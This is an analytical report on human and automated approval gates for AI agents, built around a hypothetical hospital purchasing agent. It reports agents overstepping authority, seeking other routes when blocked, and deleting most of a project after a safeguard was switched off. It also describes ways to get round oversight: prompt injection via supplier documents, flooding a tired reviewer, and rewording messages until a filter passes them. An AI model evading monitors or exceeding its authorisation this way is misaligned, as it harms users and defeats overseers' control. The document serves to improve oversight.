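Neither figure shows whether people are reading the prompts. But nearly all of these prompts are presumably harmless, so the 3% that users reject roughly estimates the false block rate, which the controlled study doesn't report. If the testers rejected harmless commands about as often, their 17% detection rate early in a session was poor but well above their false block rate. After 50 prompts, detection was down to 5%, which would be close to rubber stamping. This comparison is only a rough guide because it mixes two groups of people.

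The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so at least some of them clearly read what they approve. Plans are in plain language, come up less often, and concern what the user wants, which the user knows best. However, 39% isn't a detection rate, because most people who reject a plan probably just want something different, and there is no count of dangerous plans that got through.

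People who give single prompts little scrutiny can still oversee an agent in other ways. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Besides reviewing finished work, the developers set limits in advance, planned with the agent and watched it run. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes usage data from Anthropic that fits this account. Experienced users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. A release reviewer at the hospital has fewer such options, because a message can't be taken back once the supplier has read it.

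### Independent tests with more bad items

Two studies in which no company had a product at stake found that people do much better than 13.6%, at least in short sessions where bad requests are common.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes the study that most resembles release review. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. A malicious note in a supplier's document leads the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is on the approved list and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request shows what is wrong.

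Each of the 80 volunteers judged 12 requests, half of them bad, on one of four screens. The first screen showed a short description of the action. The second added exact details, such as the file and recipient. The third also included the user's original instruction and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth used the same facts as the third, but linked the relevant steps and showed their combined effect, such as that the attachment contained raw invoice rows.

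Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested people outside the software industry on everyday tasks such as email and travel. In one condition, 34 people approved or denied each of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for.

| Test | Share of bad items | Detection rate | False block rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% | 8% |
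| Hossain and colleagues, exact details | 50% | 57% | 10% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log | 50% | 68% | 13% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked evidence | 50% | 76% | 14% |
| Yan, approval of each action | 39% | 60% | 6% |
| Anthropic's testers | One item per session | 14% | Not reported |

The higher detection rates are consistent with an effect of rarity, but the tasks and people also differed, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from rarity.

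The first row is the most worrying for a gate. The volunteers approved 55% of the bad requests, even though they were fresh, bad requests were as common as good ones, and 12 decisions is hardly enough to build up trust in a system. The most likely reason is that the screen lacked the information they needed. With the linked evidence, they approved 24% of the bad requests and took a median of 33 seconds per decision instead of 16.

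Most of that improvement came from adding information. It is less certain that linking the information helps beyond a plain log, since the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, people did equally badly with both screens, approving seven of 30 bad requests. The better screens also led people to block more requests that were acceptable. At the hospital, going from the first row to the fourth would raise wrongly blocked messages from about 167 a day to 283.

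Yan's "bad" actions were milder. Participants denied most requests to read private messages, but 88% let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do. Many users would welcome such a call, so part of the 40% of "bad" actions that participants let through reflects preference rather than inattention.

In another of Yan's conditions, 35 people first set their own rules for when the agent had to ask, which cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9. They blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than people who were asked about every action, and most of what got through was activity they had approved when asked. This shows that people who see fewer prompts won't necessarily judge each one better. It doesn't test fatigue, because with only 18 actions neither group had much chance to tire.

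Other researchers have found that prompts often don't tell people enough to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and traced 31 of them partly to prompts that showed a command but not its effects. Approving "python3 setup.py", for example, authorises whatever code is in that script. OpenAI, which has an interest in promoting its own automatic reviewer, likewise says that users approve commands they don't fully understand because of fatigue, lack of expertise or both. Many people also don't read prompts carefully. Only three of 16 participants in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) said they did when asked before the experiment.

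But more information can overwhelm people. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when they reviewed long records of an agent's actions. A redesigned display made them more confident, especially when they were wrong. The hospital's reviewer needs the Tuesday message and the linked file, but probably not everything the purchasing agent has done since Monday.

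### Trust that builds over months

Habits that form over months are hard to study in a laboratory. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) used public records from GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The study covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people, each of whom had reviewed at least ten changes written by AI agents.

Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of reviews that requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Comments per review fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last. Approval of human-written code fell over the same months in the same projects, so reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general.

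Yu and colleagues consider habituation the best explanation. They argue that reviewers who had only learned that the agents were reliable would approve more but inspect just as closely, so they would not comment less. But reviewers mostly comment when they find something wrong, so better code from the agents would raise approvals and reduce comments even if reviewers read just as carefully. The agents received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of the code's quality.

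They also find that approval tracks the number of reviews a person has done more closely than the date, which would be evidence against better code as the cause. But the two are hard to separate, because reviewers gain experience as time passes. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), a follow-up, repeats this result but uses the same collection of code reviews, so it isn't independent confirmation. It also looked for signs of habituation in the wording of reviewers' comments, but the comments, with a median of 11 words, were too short for many standard measures. Those measures probably wouldn't work on the hospital reviewers' notes either.

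Even at the end, these reviewers approved only 42% of changes, compared with 97% for permission prompts. Code review is slow and visible to other programmers, and a reviewer may well have to maintain the code. A similar sense of ownership might help at the hospital if the people who release messages also deal with the supplier afterwards.

*Looks Fine to Me* shows in more detail how people become less careful after an agent succeeds. One person interviewed for the same project said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." The study's 36 participants caught 28 of the 71 hidden defects in code that had passed the visible checks. They caught 12 of 24 when the defect came straight after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small, and having seen a failure at any earlier point made no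 difference overall, so one success may not always cancel the effect of seeing a failure.

The same participants caught 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after seeing how their first three solutions had turned out. Detection therefore doesn't have to fall as the work goes on. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but learning what one has missed probably helps too. A release reviewer rarely gets this feedback, because a supplier that learns the hospital's price ceiling has good reason to keep quiet about it. Planted messages could provide it if the gate showed reviewers afterwards which ones they had released.

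*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. This matters if the hospital wants to use past approvals to decide which messages no longer need review. A run of 200 approvals for one kind of message may mean that those messages are safe, or that the reviewer was rushing to clear a queue.

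### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", which they see as a deeper problem than tired or trusting reviewers.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi apply to agents what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. As a machine takes over more of a job, the operator gets less practice and knows less about what is going on, but still has to step in when something unusual happens. To oversee an agent, they argue, people need to know the subject, follow the current situation and think critically, and they lose all three abilities when the agent does the work. Current products make this worse by asking for frequent approvals while giving little help with judging them.

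Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that an agent did well and use it in training. If tired people approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which will make the next round of review harder.

The hospital's purchasing officer used to write to suppliers every day and learned what suppliers could infer from a delivery date or a mention of a board meeting. After two years of approving an agent's drafts, the officer may have forgotten much of this, and a new colleague may never have learned it. This lack of knowledge wouldn't show up as fatigue, and rest wouldn't fix it.

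The evidence that reviewers catch fewer errors as approvals accumulate is suggestive but indirect. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi cite studies that link AI use to weaker skills and less critical thinking, early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with language models, and developers' own accounts of losing touch with the code they have to review. None of these measures whether people who approve agents' work for months catch fewer errors than they did at the start. Yu and colleagues come closest to measuring this, but they can't rule out that the code improved. The feedback loop is a reasonable prediction, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it as a risk, not as something they have observed.

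One objection is that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise as they happen. A release gate falls between the two. The reviewer gets a finished text and can take time over it, which is easier than supervising a running agent, but the approval takes effect immediately. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi partly agree, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that people seldom study them closely, and that no display can make up for a shift that is too long.

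They do believe that better design can support human review. Some of their proposals would suit a release gate well:

- Reviewers record their own view before they see the software's recommendation.
- The gate plants known errors, and a reviewer who misses one gets a break, a different task or retraining.
- Managers limit the length of sessions and rotate people between tasks.
- Reviewers regularly do the underlying work without AI, so the purchasing officer would still handle some negotiations in person.
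- People who benefit from a message going out don't approve it, and nobody's pay depends on the number of approvals.

Planted errors, breaks and rotation don't depend on reviewers noticing that their attention has slipped. Reviewers may well not notice, since participants in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they missed a defect.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for whatever is measured. They also cite early evidence that users dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. Most of their list comes from research on other kinds of work, and they don't test it on people who approve agents' actions or messages.

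Some of these measures also take time that busy reviewers don't have. If writing down a view first adds 30 seconds to each two-minute review, a reviewer who gets 24 messages an hour goes from 80% busy to 100%, which leaves no time to clear a backlog.

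## How delay and refusals push traffic around the gate

When reviewers fall behind, the hospital's buyers have to wait, but they may have other ways to reach the supplier.

If the reviewer is busy 95% of the time, a message takes 40 minutes on average to clear the gate, and a blocked message has to go through again after a rewrite. Going around the gate may take a minute, and a buyer can weigh the time saved against the perceived risk of getting caught. A longer queue or a stricter reviewer makes going around more attractive.

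Refusals also make the gate less credible, because nearly all of them are mistakes. With the fullest screen that Hossain and colleagues tested, the hospital's reviewers would rightly block about seven messages a day and wrongly block 283. A buyer who assumes a refusal is a mistake would be right about 98% of the time.

Buyers frustrated by delays or refusals can ask for an exception for themselves or a standing permission for a whole class of messages. They can also move the conversation to another channel or, if the software allows it, switch review off. All of these reduce what the reviewer sees, though exceptions and standing permissions tend to leave a record.

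Messages that bypass the gate also shorten its queue, so a manager who watched only the queue would think the problem had been fixed. Suppose a reviewer gets 28.5 messages an hour and buyers then take a fifth of them elsewhere. The reviewer would be busy 76% of the time, and the average time at the gate would drop from 40 minutes to just over eight.

### Discs on a Secret network

The best-documented case of people carrying data around controlled connections comes from SIPRNet, the US military's Secret-level network. *Joint Statement for the Record* (Takai and Ferguson, 2011), testimony by two Defense Department officials, describes it as a classified internet with 400,000 to 500,000 users in the department. CBS News' *Military Bans Removable Media after WikiLeaks* reports that classified computers often had no network connection or very little bandwidth, so a disc or flash drive was often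 the easiest way to move a file between machines. An internal review found that units in the field relied too much on these discs and drives.

Commanders had knowingly allowed troops to use removable media to move data quickly between security domains, or from American systems to those of coalition partners, which are the transfers release review exists to control. *Information Sharing in the Era of WikiLeaks* (2012), the transcript of the hearing by the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, records Ferguson's explanation. Many agencies in the United States had closed off their computers' media ports for a decade or more, but in war zones the priority was speed, "so we took that risk".

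The department had already banned flash drives in 2008, after a worm spread through them. In February 2010 it allowed limited use again under very specific circumstances, although the Air Force kept its own ban (Hoggatt, 2010, *Thumb drives/flash media still prohibited on Air Force network*). People could still write CDs, and Chelsea Manning, then an Army private, used CDs to copy the documents that WikiLeaks published that year. Manning meant to leak the documents and wasn't trying to avoid a queue, but used a route that the military had left open for people in a hurry.

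On 27 November 2010, US Cyber Command ordered every Defense Department organisation to disable writing to removable media on SIPRNet machines by default. The U.S. Army Information Technology Agency's *ITA Notification* (2010), which passed the order on to the agency's users, warns that unauthorised transfers "routinely occur" on classified networks. Anyone who needed an exception had to name the people and machines involved and show that a mission depended on it, and one official decided each case.

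Major General Richard Webber, who issued the Air Force's version of the ban, admitted in the order that it could slow operations and warned that anyone who ignored it could face a court-martial. A military source quoted by UPI (2010) complained, "Now they're taking away our hammers." People who still had to move files would use one of a limited number of supervised machines, with a second person present. So the order made bypassing the approved route much riskier but did little to speed up that route.

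Contractors on the network needed more paperwork. The Defense Security Service's *Checklist for NISP contractors connecting to DoD networks* requires them to suspend all transfers until the agency has approved their procedures. A contractor then lists the employees who need to write files and asks its government customer for a "Risk Acceptance Letter" authorising those employees. Adding an employee requires a new letter. Exceptions are therefore slow to get, and each one has been accepted as a risk, in writing, by someone outside the company.

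The Department of Defense (2010) called the ban a "temporary technical solution". More than fifteen years later, the ban is still on its inspection checklist. Inspectors using the June 2026 version, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *Classified Reproduction* (2026), check that writing is off by default, that an authorising official has approved everyone who transfers data, and that the security manager keeps a list of those people.

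According to these sources, people used the discs because of poor connections and the pace of operations. None cites slow release reviewers as a cause, so the case shows more generally what people do when the approved route is slow, whatever the reason.

### How often the military granted exceptions

By March 2011, the department had disabled writing on all but about 12% of SIPRNet machines. Most of the exceptions were in deployed areas. Takai and Ferguson call these machines "few". They give no total, but if there was roughly one machine per user, 48,000 to 60,000 machines could still write.

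The 12% is a share of machines, so it doesn't measure how many requests the approving officials refused or how much data left through the machines they exempted. One shared machine at a busy headquarters could easily write more files than a hundred desktops used to. The department's security software reported every write on an exempted machine and every unauthorised attempt on the others, so officials could have counted both. There seem to be no public figures for either, or for the exception rate in later years.

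An audit of the National Security Agency suggests that exceptions accumulate. In 2013, after the contractor Edward Snowden took about 1.5 million documents, the NSA set out to reduce the number of people authorised to move data on removable media. The Department of Defense Inspector General reported in August 2016 that the agency hadn't known how many people were authorised, because its manually kept list had become corrupted. In January 2014, the NSA made everyone reapply. It received fewer requests than its unsupported estimate of the old total and declared the reduction complete. The number of authorised people rose steadily over the next twelve months.

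The NSA lost count of its exceptions, and the number then grew during a campaign to cut them, so the hospital shouldn't expect its own list to stay short unless it regularly removes entries. The published audit redacts the numbers, and the growth may reflect real needs. The NSA replied that its mission requirements shift daily.

### Switching off prompts for AI agents

A SIPRNet user needed someone else's approval to get around the ban, but a person who is tired of an AI coding agent's permission prompts can often switch them off. This evidence, too, is about actions rather than messages.

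*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* covers 290 reports of file mishaps from February 2024 to March 2026. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 of those 105, the user had let the agent's actions go ahead automatically. According to the study, users did this because they could otherwise face hundreds of prompts in a session.

Refusals had a similar effect. One user switched off a safeguard against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files. This also removed the protection for everything afterwards, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. Some tools run commands in a sandbox, a restricted environment, and offer to rerun a failed command outside it. The study found that repeated offers push people to disable the sandbox entirely.

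Anthropic has published figures on how common such choices are in Claude Code. The first two rows below come from its analysis of millions of interactions in early 2026, which The Decoder described in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The other rows come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement and are as of June.

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| New users' sessions with full auto-approval | About 20% |
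| Sessions with full auto-approval, among users with about 750 sessions behind them | Over 40% |
| Interactive sessions that start with prompts bypassed | 25% |
| Users who have ever bypassed prompts, or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |
| Active command-line users who have written a standing rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |

These figures can't be added together or read as a trend. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" once, months ago, counts towards the 62%, while the 25% is a share of sessions. The first two rows may also cover different kinds of people, since those who stay for 750 sessions could have been more trusting from the start. Anthropic had a reason to publish high numbers, but it can count its own product's settings directly.

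The standing rules are probably the easiest to forget about. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% are broad enough to have much the same effect. If these are shares of all active users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote one that allows almost anything. The share of users with a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. Anthropic's automatic mode sets the broadest rules aside, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

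Comparing the two sources can't show whether skipping the prompts made a difference. Auto-approval played a part in 28% of the 290 reports, which is close to the 25% of sessions that started with prompts bypassed. But the reports cover 13 tools over two years, and people rarely file a report when nothing goes wrong. Sessions without prompts may also be longer, giving the agent more chances to do damage.

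Some people who skip prompts have good reasons. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 82.2% of practitioners said they were more likely to grant permission when the agent worked in a controlled or isolated environment. If an agent can reach only a disposable copy of the files, a prompt protects little. Anthropic's figures don't separate these sessions from those where an agent could reach something valuable.

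Other people can't stand the interruptions. One practitioner, who sometimes bypasses permissions from the start, said that prompts defeat the point of a faster tool if "every 10 seconds I have to click something". About a fifth of those surveyed approve requests by default, but slightly more, 22.4%, refuse to give blanket permission and want the agent to ask every time.

### Whether watching replaces approving

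Anthropic has a more charitable explanation for the rise in auto-approval. New users approve each step, so they seldom need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. The Decoder reports that new users interrupt about 5% of work steps and experienced users about 9%. Users' own accounts fit this explanation. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect agents while they work, and 52.3% said they check the results afterwards.

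Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) tested part of this explanation in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, using a survey of 203 developers. If developers compensate for giving agents more autonomy, those who give more would read the remaining prompts more closely or use more safeguards. They were asked how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities, such as planning and testing, and how often they approved seven types of action without close review. In 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action type, developers who gave more autonomy also approved more often without close review. None of the 110 comparisons between autonomy and safeguards showed a significant link.

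Developers who click through prompts may still compensate by watching the agent work. In the same survey, 57% said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and someone who does this well could click through prompts with little risk. But only 20% said they log or audit what agents do, so most would struggle to find out later what they had missed. These answers are self-reports, and developers probably overestimate how closely they watch.

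The reasons people give for interrupting are more of a problem for the charitable reading. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Some of that gap may be because risky commands are rarer. In Anthropic's data, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections, followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive. People seem to watch mainly for bad work, so a buyer might see no reason to step in if the hospital's agent negotiated an excellent price and mentioned the board's spending limit along the way.

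An interruption rate of 9% also doesn't measure how much people watched. Someone who followed every step and found nothing wrong would interrupt as rarely as someone who wasn't watching.

Experienced users probably replace some approval with monitoring, but there is no good evidence that they replace all of it. Monitoring also suits code better than messages, because messages can't be taken back.

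People make all of these choices, but an agent may also try an unapproved route by itself when its approved route fails or is blocked. This risk calls for limits on what the agent can reach.

### How much the gate still sees

All of these detours lower the gated share, the part of the traffic that still goes through the gate. If bad messages go through the gate as often as other messages do, then

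$$\text{share of all bad messages stopped} = g \times s$$

where $g$ is the gated share and $s$ is the share of bad messages reaching the gate that the filter and reviewers stop between them. A gate that stops 80% of the bad messages it sees, but sees only 60% of them, stops 48%. More than half get through, although every test of the gate itself would give a score of 80%.

Bad messages may not be spread evenly across the traffic, though. The gate keeps the riskier traffic if buyers mostly divert routine reorders because the wait annoys them, but it loses the messages it was built to catch if they mostly divert those they expect the reviewer to refuse. Every row of the next table starts from 100 bad messages and the assumption that 60% of all traffic still goes through the gate.

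| What people divert | Bad messages that reach the gate | Stopped | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly routine messages | 80 | 64 | 36 |
| All kinds equally | 60 | 48 | 52 |
| Mostly messages they expect the reviewer to refuse | 30 | 24 | 76 |

The first and third rows use invented figures, but they show that a gate can be fairly useful or nearly useless at the same gated share. Buyers who have learned from the hospital's false refusals which topics get messages blocked know which messages to send another way.

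A stricter gate can therefore stop fewer bad messages overall. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers caught 57% of bad requests when the screen showed exact details and 76% when it showed linked evidence. Suppose the hospital's reviewers see every gated message and do equally well. If the linked-evidence screen slows them enough to cut the gated share of traffic from 80% to 60%, the hospital gains nothing, because it catches about 46% of bad messages either way (0.8 × 0.57 = 0.6 × 0.76). If the gated share falls below 60%, the hospital catches fewer bad messages than it would with the exact-details screen.

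To measure the gated share, the hospital needs records from outside the gate, because the gate's own log contains only the traffic that stayed. Planted messages don't help either, since they test what happens at the gate. The hospital could, for example, pick 50 recent orders at random and check how many of the negotiations appear in the log. If 30 do, the gated share for orders is about 60%, give or take 14 percentage points. That sample would leave out conversations that didn't end in an order, including any in which the supplier learned the price ceiling and the hospital walked away.

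## Ways to spend human review on fewer decisions

If the hospital asks its reviewers for fewer decisions, the queue gets shorter and buyers have less reason to bypass review. Reviewers may also judge the remaining messages better. Turan's June 2026 simulation of a reviewer who gets tired gives a rough idea of how much that could matter.

### Fewer reviews for a tiring reviewer

In the simulation, the chance that the reviewer stops a dangerous action is

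$$r(\ell) = \max\bigl(0.2,\ 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\ \ell - C)\bigr)$$

where $\ell$ is the number of reviews so far and $C$ is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. With $C = 25$, the reviewer stops 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th review and only 20% from the 65th on. A filter scores each action for risk and sends those above a cut-off to the reviewer. Turan looked for the cut-off that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

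| Reviews before tiring ($C$) | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending the reviewer fewer actions helps only if the filter drops harmless ones, so that the reviewer reaches the dangerous ones sooner. Dropping actions at random would make the gate worse, because even the exhausted reviewer stops one dangerous action in five.

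The hospital's 14 reviewers each read about 144 flagged messages a day. If they tired as in the simulation with $C = 25$, they would stop about 45% of the bad messages they saw. If a higher cut-off left them 65 messages each, they would stop about 75%. The higher cut-off would stop more bad messages overall as long as those 65 still included more than 60% of the bad messages in the original 144. A random selection of 65 would include about 45%.

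These numbers depend on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed. His test set also has only 125 actions, and he labelled 83 of them as needing approval or blocking, whereas fewer than one in 200 of the hospital's flagged messages is bad. The labels are also debatable, because Turan's three simulated reviewers reached a kappa of 0.52 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), and their majority view differed from his label on about a quarter of the actions. The simulation is good evidence that a best cut-off can exist below 100%, but the hospital can't use it to set its own cut-off.

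An attacker can also exploit the reviewer's fatigue. Turan simulated an attack that hides a malicious action behind a stream of harmless ones. When the filter sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the filter sent 26%, the attack failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. With 250, it succeeded 80% of the time under either setting. A hostile supplier's agent could try this with polite questions about delivery slots. The hospital could limit how many messages from one supplier reach the queue in a day, so that a flood mostly delays that supplier's own business.

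### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Claude Code's auto mode removes most human approvals. Read-only actions and most edits inside the user's project go ahead unchecked, and a classifier checks nearly everything else.

According to *Permission modes*, Anthropic's current documentation for the product, the classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's proposed actions and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic removes the explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and the file and web page contents because they could contain hidden hostile instructions.

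A message filter can copy only part of this. The hospital can hide the purchasing agent's reasons for sending a draft from the filter, but the filter still has to read the draft. If the supplier's agent wrote the message, the filter has to read text that an outsider controls.

The classifier works in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower check reasons through the same material and can reverse the decision. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions by its employees' agents, on "overeager" actions, in which an agent went beyond what the user had authorised, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

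| | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | Misses, 52 overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The sample included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A message filter could make the same mistake if a buyer wrote "get this order closed today" and the filter treated that as permission to reveal the spending limit.

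Suppose a message filter had the error rates in the bottom row for overeager actions. On the hospital's 100,000 daily messages, it would catch eight of the ten bad messages and raise about 400 false alarms. Reading all the flagged messages would take three reviewers instead of 14. Reviewers could also read the messages that the quick check flagged and the slower check cleared, but they would have to read about 8,100 more messages a day to find one more bad one.

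In auto mode, a blocked action normally goes back to the agent, which looks for another way to do the task. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and users can't change those limits. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. If an unattended run has nobody to ask, the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent keeps working.

A limit of this kind would also help against agents that reword a message until it passes. If a filter missed 17% of bad messages and each rewording had an independent chance of passing, an agent with three tries would get a bad message through 43% of the time, and an agent with no limit would eventually succeed. In most sessions, Claude Code now gives the agent the name of the rule it broke instead of a written explanation, so the agent has less help with rewording.

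Anthropic already uses the classifier to check each message between agents before delivery, but by default it allows messages between agents working together in the same session. It also checks the handoff when one agent delegates work to another, because the receiving agent treats the task as if a user had asked for it, and a later check might wrongly assume that a person had authorised it. The classifier can refuse the handoff, but when the work comes back it can only attach a warning to the report. This is probably the closest thing in wide use to automated release review of agent messages, but Anthropic hasn't published error rates for it.

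### Whether auto mode is safer in real use

Anthropic reports that 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 6.3% of sessions with manual approval. "Serious" means at least as bad as deleting rows from a live database.

These shares cover only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged, from users who had agreed to share their data, and a model graded the harm. A difference in how often each mode gets flagged could produce the whole gap. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, with six seriously harmful ones, all flagged. If the safety system flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions in total, the shares would be 6% and 2.4%, even though serious harm was equally common in both modes.

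The users and tasks probably differed too, since auto mode was still opt-in. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about business customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when he works on live infrastructure. If many people do this, manual sessions will include more of the work where serious harm is possible. Auto mode sessions may run longer, though, which gives the agent more time to cause harm and would bias the comparison the other way. The field data fit the claim that auto mode is safer than typical manual approval, but they are much weaker evidence than the controlled study of 1,053 testers, where the classifier and the testers judged the same commands.

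Outside tests have had mixed results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in spring 2026 on tasks that deliberately left the agent's authority unclear. The system missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. More than a third of all actions never reached the classifier because they were edits inside the project. Among the actions that did reach it, the classifier missed 70% of those it should have stopped and wrongly blocked 32% of the acceptable ones. Ji and colleagues point out that their tasks were much harder than ordinary work, so this doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In tests by the safety company Apollo Research, using attacks designed to get past it, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

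In a test that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode through hostile text succeeded. The attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, so they cover less variety than 720 different scenarios would. Willison asked for more independent confirmation, and Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that an outside researcher's attacks later succeeded in small samples.

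A classifier's miss rate therefore depends heavily on the cases it gets. The hospital would have to test a filter on its own messages, particularly those where it's unclear what the buyer authorised.

### Changing what the person decides

The hospital can also ask people to decide something other than whether to release each message.

| What the person approves | Number of decisions | What can still go wrong |
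|---|---|---|
| A plan for a negotiation | One per negotiation | A message departs from the plan or reveals too much while following it |
| A standing channel between two agents | One per channel, plus renewals | Someone uses an old approval for a new purpose |
| A fixed message format | One per format | Permitted values reveal something in combination |
| Only messages with serious consequences | One per such message | The filter doesn't recognise the consequence |

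**Plans.** A buyer could approve a plan that lets the agent request forty pumps by mid-March and discuss delivery, but not budgets. People seem to engage with plans more than with single prompts, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. However, a plan covers what the agent intends to do, and the agent might still write "we could stretch to twenty-four hundred" in a negotiation that otherwise follows the plan, so something still has to check its messages against the plan. Claude Code users who approve a plan choose whether to check the later steps themselves or leave that to the classifier.

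**Standing channels.** In Luo and Leon-Garcia's design, a written specification lists which other agents each agent may contact and where a person must approve. Separate software between the agents enforces the specification. It can allow a message, block it, remove part of it or send it to a person, and it can check whether an earlier approval already covers the message. Agents can ask for wider permissions, but nobody can grant more than the specification allows without a separately authorised change to it.

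Luo and Leon-Garcia ran a prototype 50 times on each of three specifications. A script approved everything at the human checkpoints. The runs therefore show that software can stop a message and wait for a decision, but they don't test how well people make those decisions.

With 10,000 possible pairs of hospital and supplier agents, the hospital might prefer to approve whole suppliers, which would take far fewer decisions, though each would cover more. Many users of coding agents have written standing rules that allow almost anything, so approval of a supplier should probably name the permitted topics and expire after a few months. Claude Code's classifier sensibly treats a user's approval as covering one named action unless the user clearly makes it a standing one. It also rereads the user's restrictions from the conversation, so a restriction can disappear when the software shortens a long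 conversation. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a fixed rule. The hospital should likewise store its limits in the gate rather than in the agents' instructions.

**Fixed formats.** Once someone has approved an order form's fields and their permitted values, reviewers don't need to decide on each message that uses the form. The hospital could let agents use the form for routine reorders and send only free text through the filter. This would eliminate most of the filter's false alarms about brackets and flow rates.

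**Serious consequences.** Requiring human review only for irreversible actions works well for coding, where most edits are easy to undo. It would hardly reduce the number of messages to review, because the hospital can't take back any message it sends. The hospital would instead have to select messages by their possible consequences, and have a person review those that contain new bank details, commitments above a set amount, or any mention of budgets.

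Some of Vorwerck's customers make a similar distinction. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each of the agent's comments on colleagues' work before it goes out. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people. Both are happy to give up approving commands but want to keep approving messages. Anthropic chose these customers for a promotional article, so they aren't a representative sample.

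### Tiered approval

Several companies combine these approaches, according to the companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). OpenAI's Operator, an agent that used websites on a user's behalf, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a yes or no, or hand the proposed action back so that a person can change it. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject an action.

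Letting reviewers edit messages would be especially useful at a release gate. For example, a reviewer who can delete a sentence about a board meeting doesn't have to send the whole draft back, so the agent doesn't have to resubmit it and the queue stays shorter.

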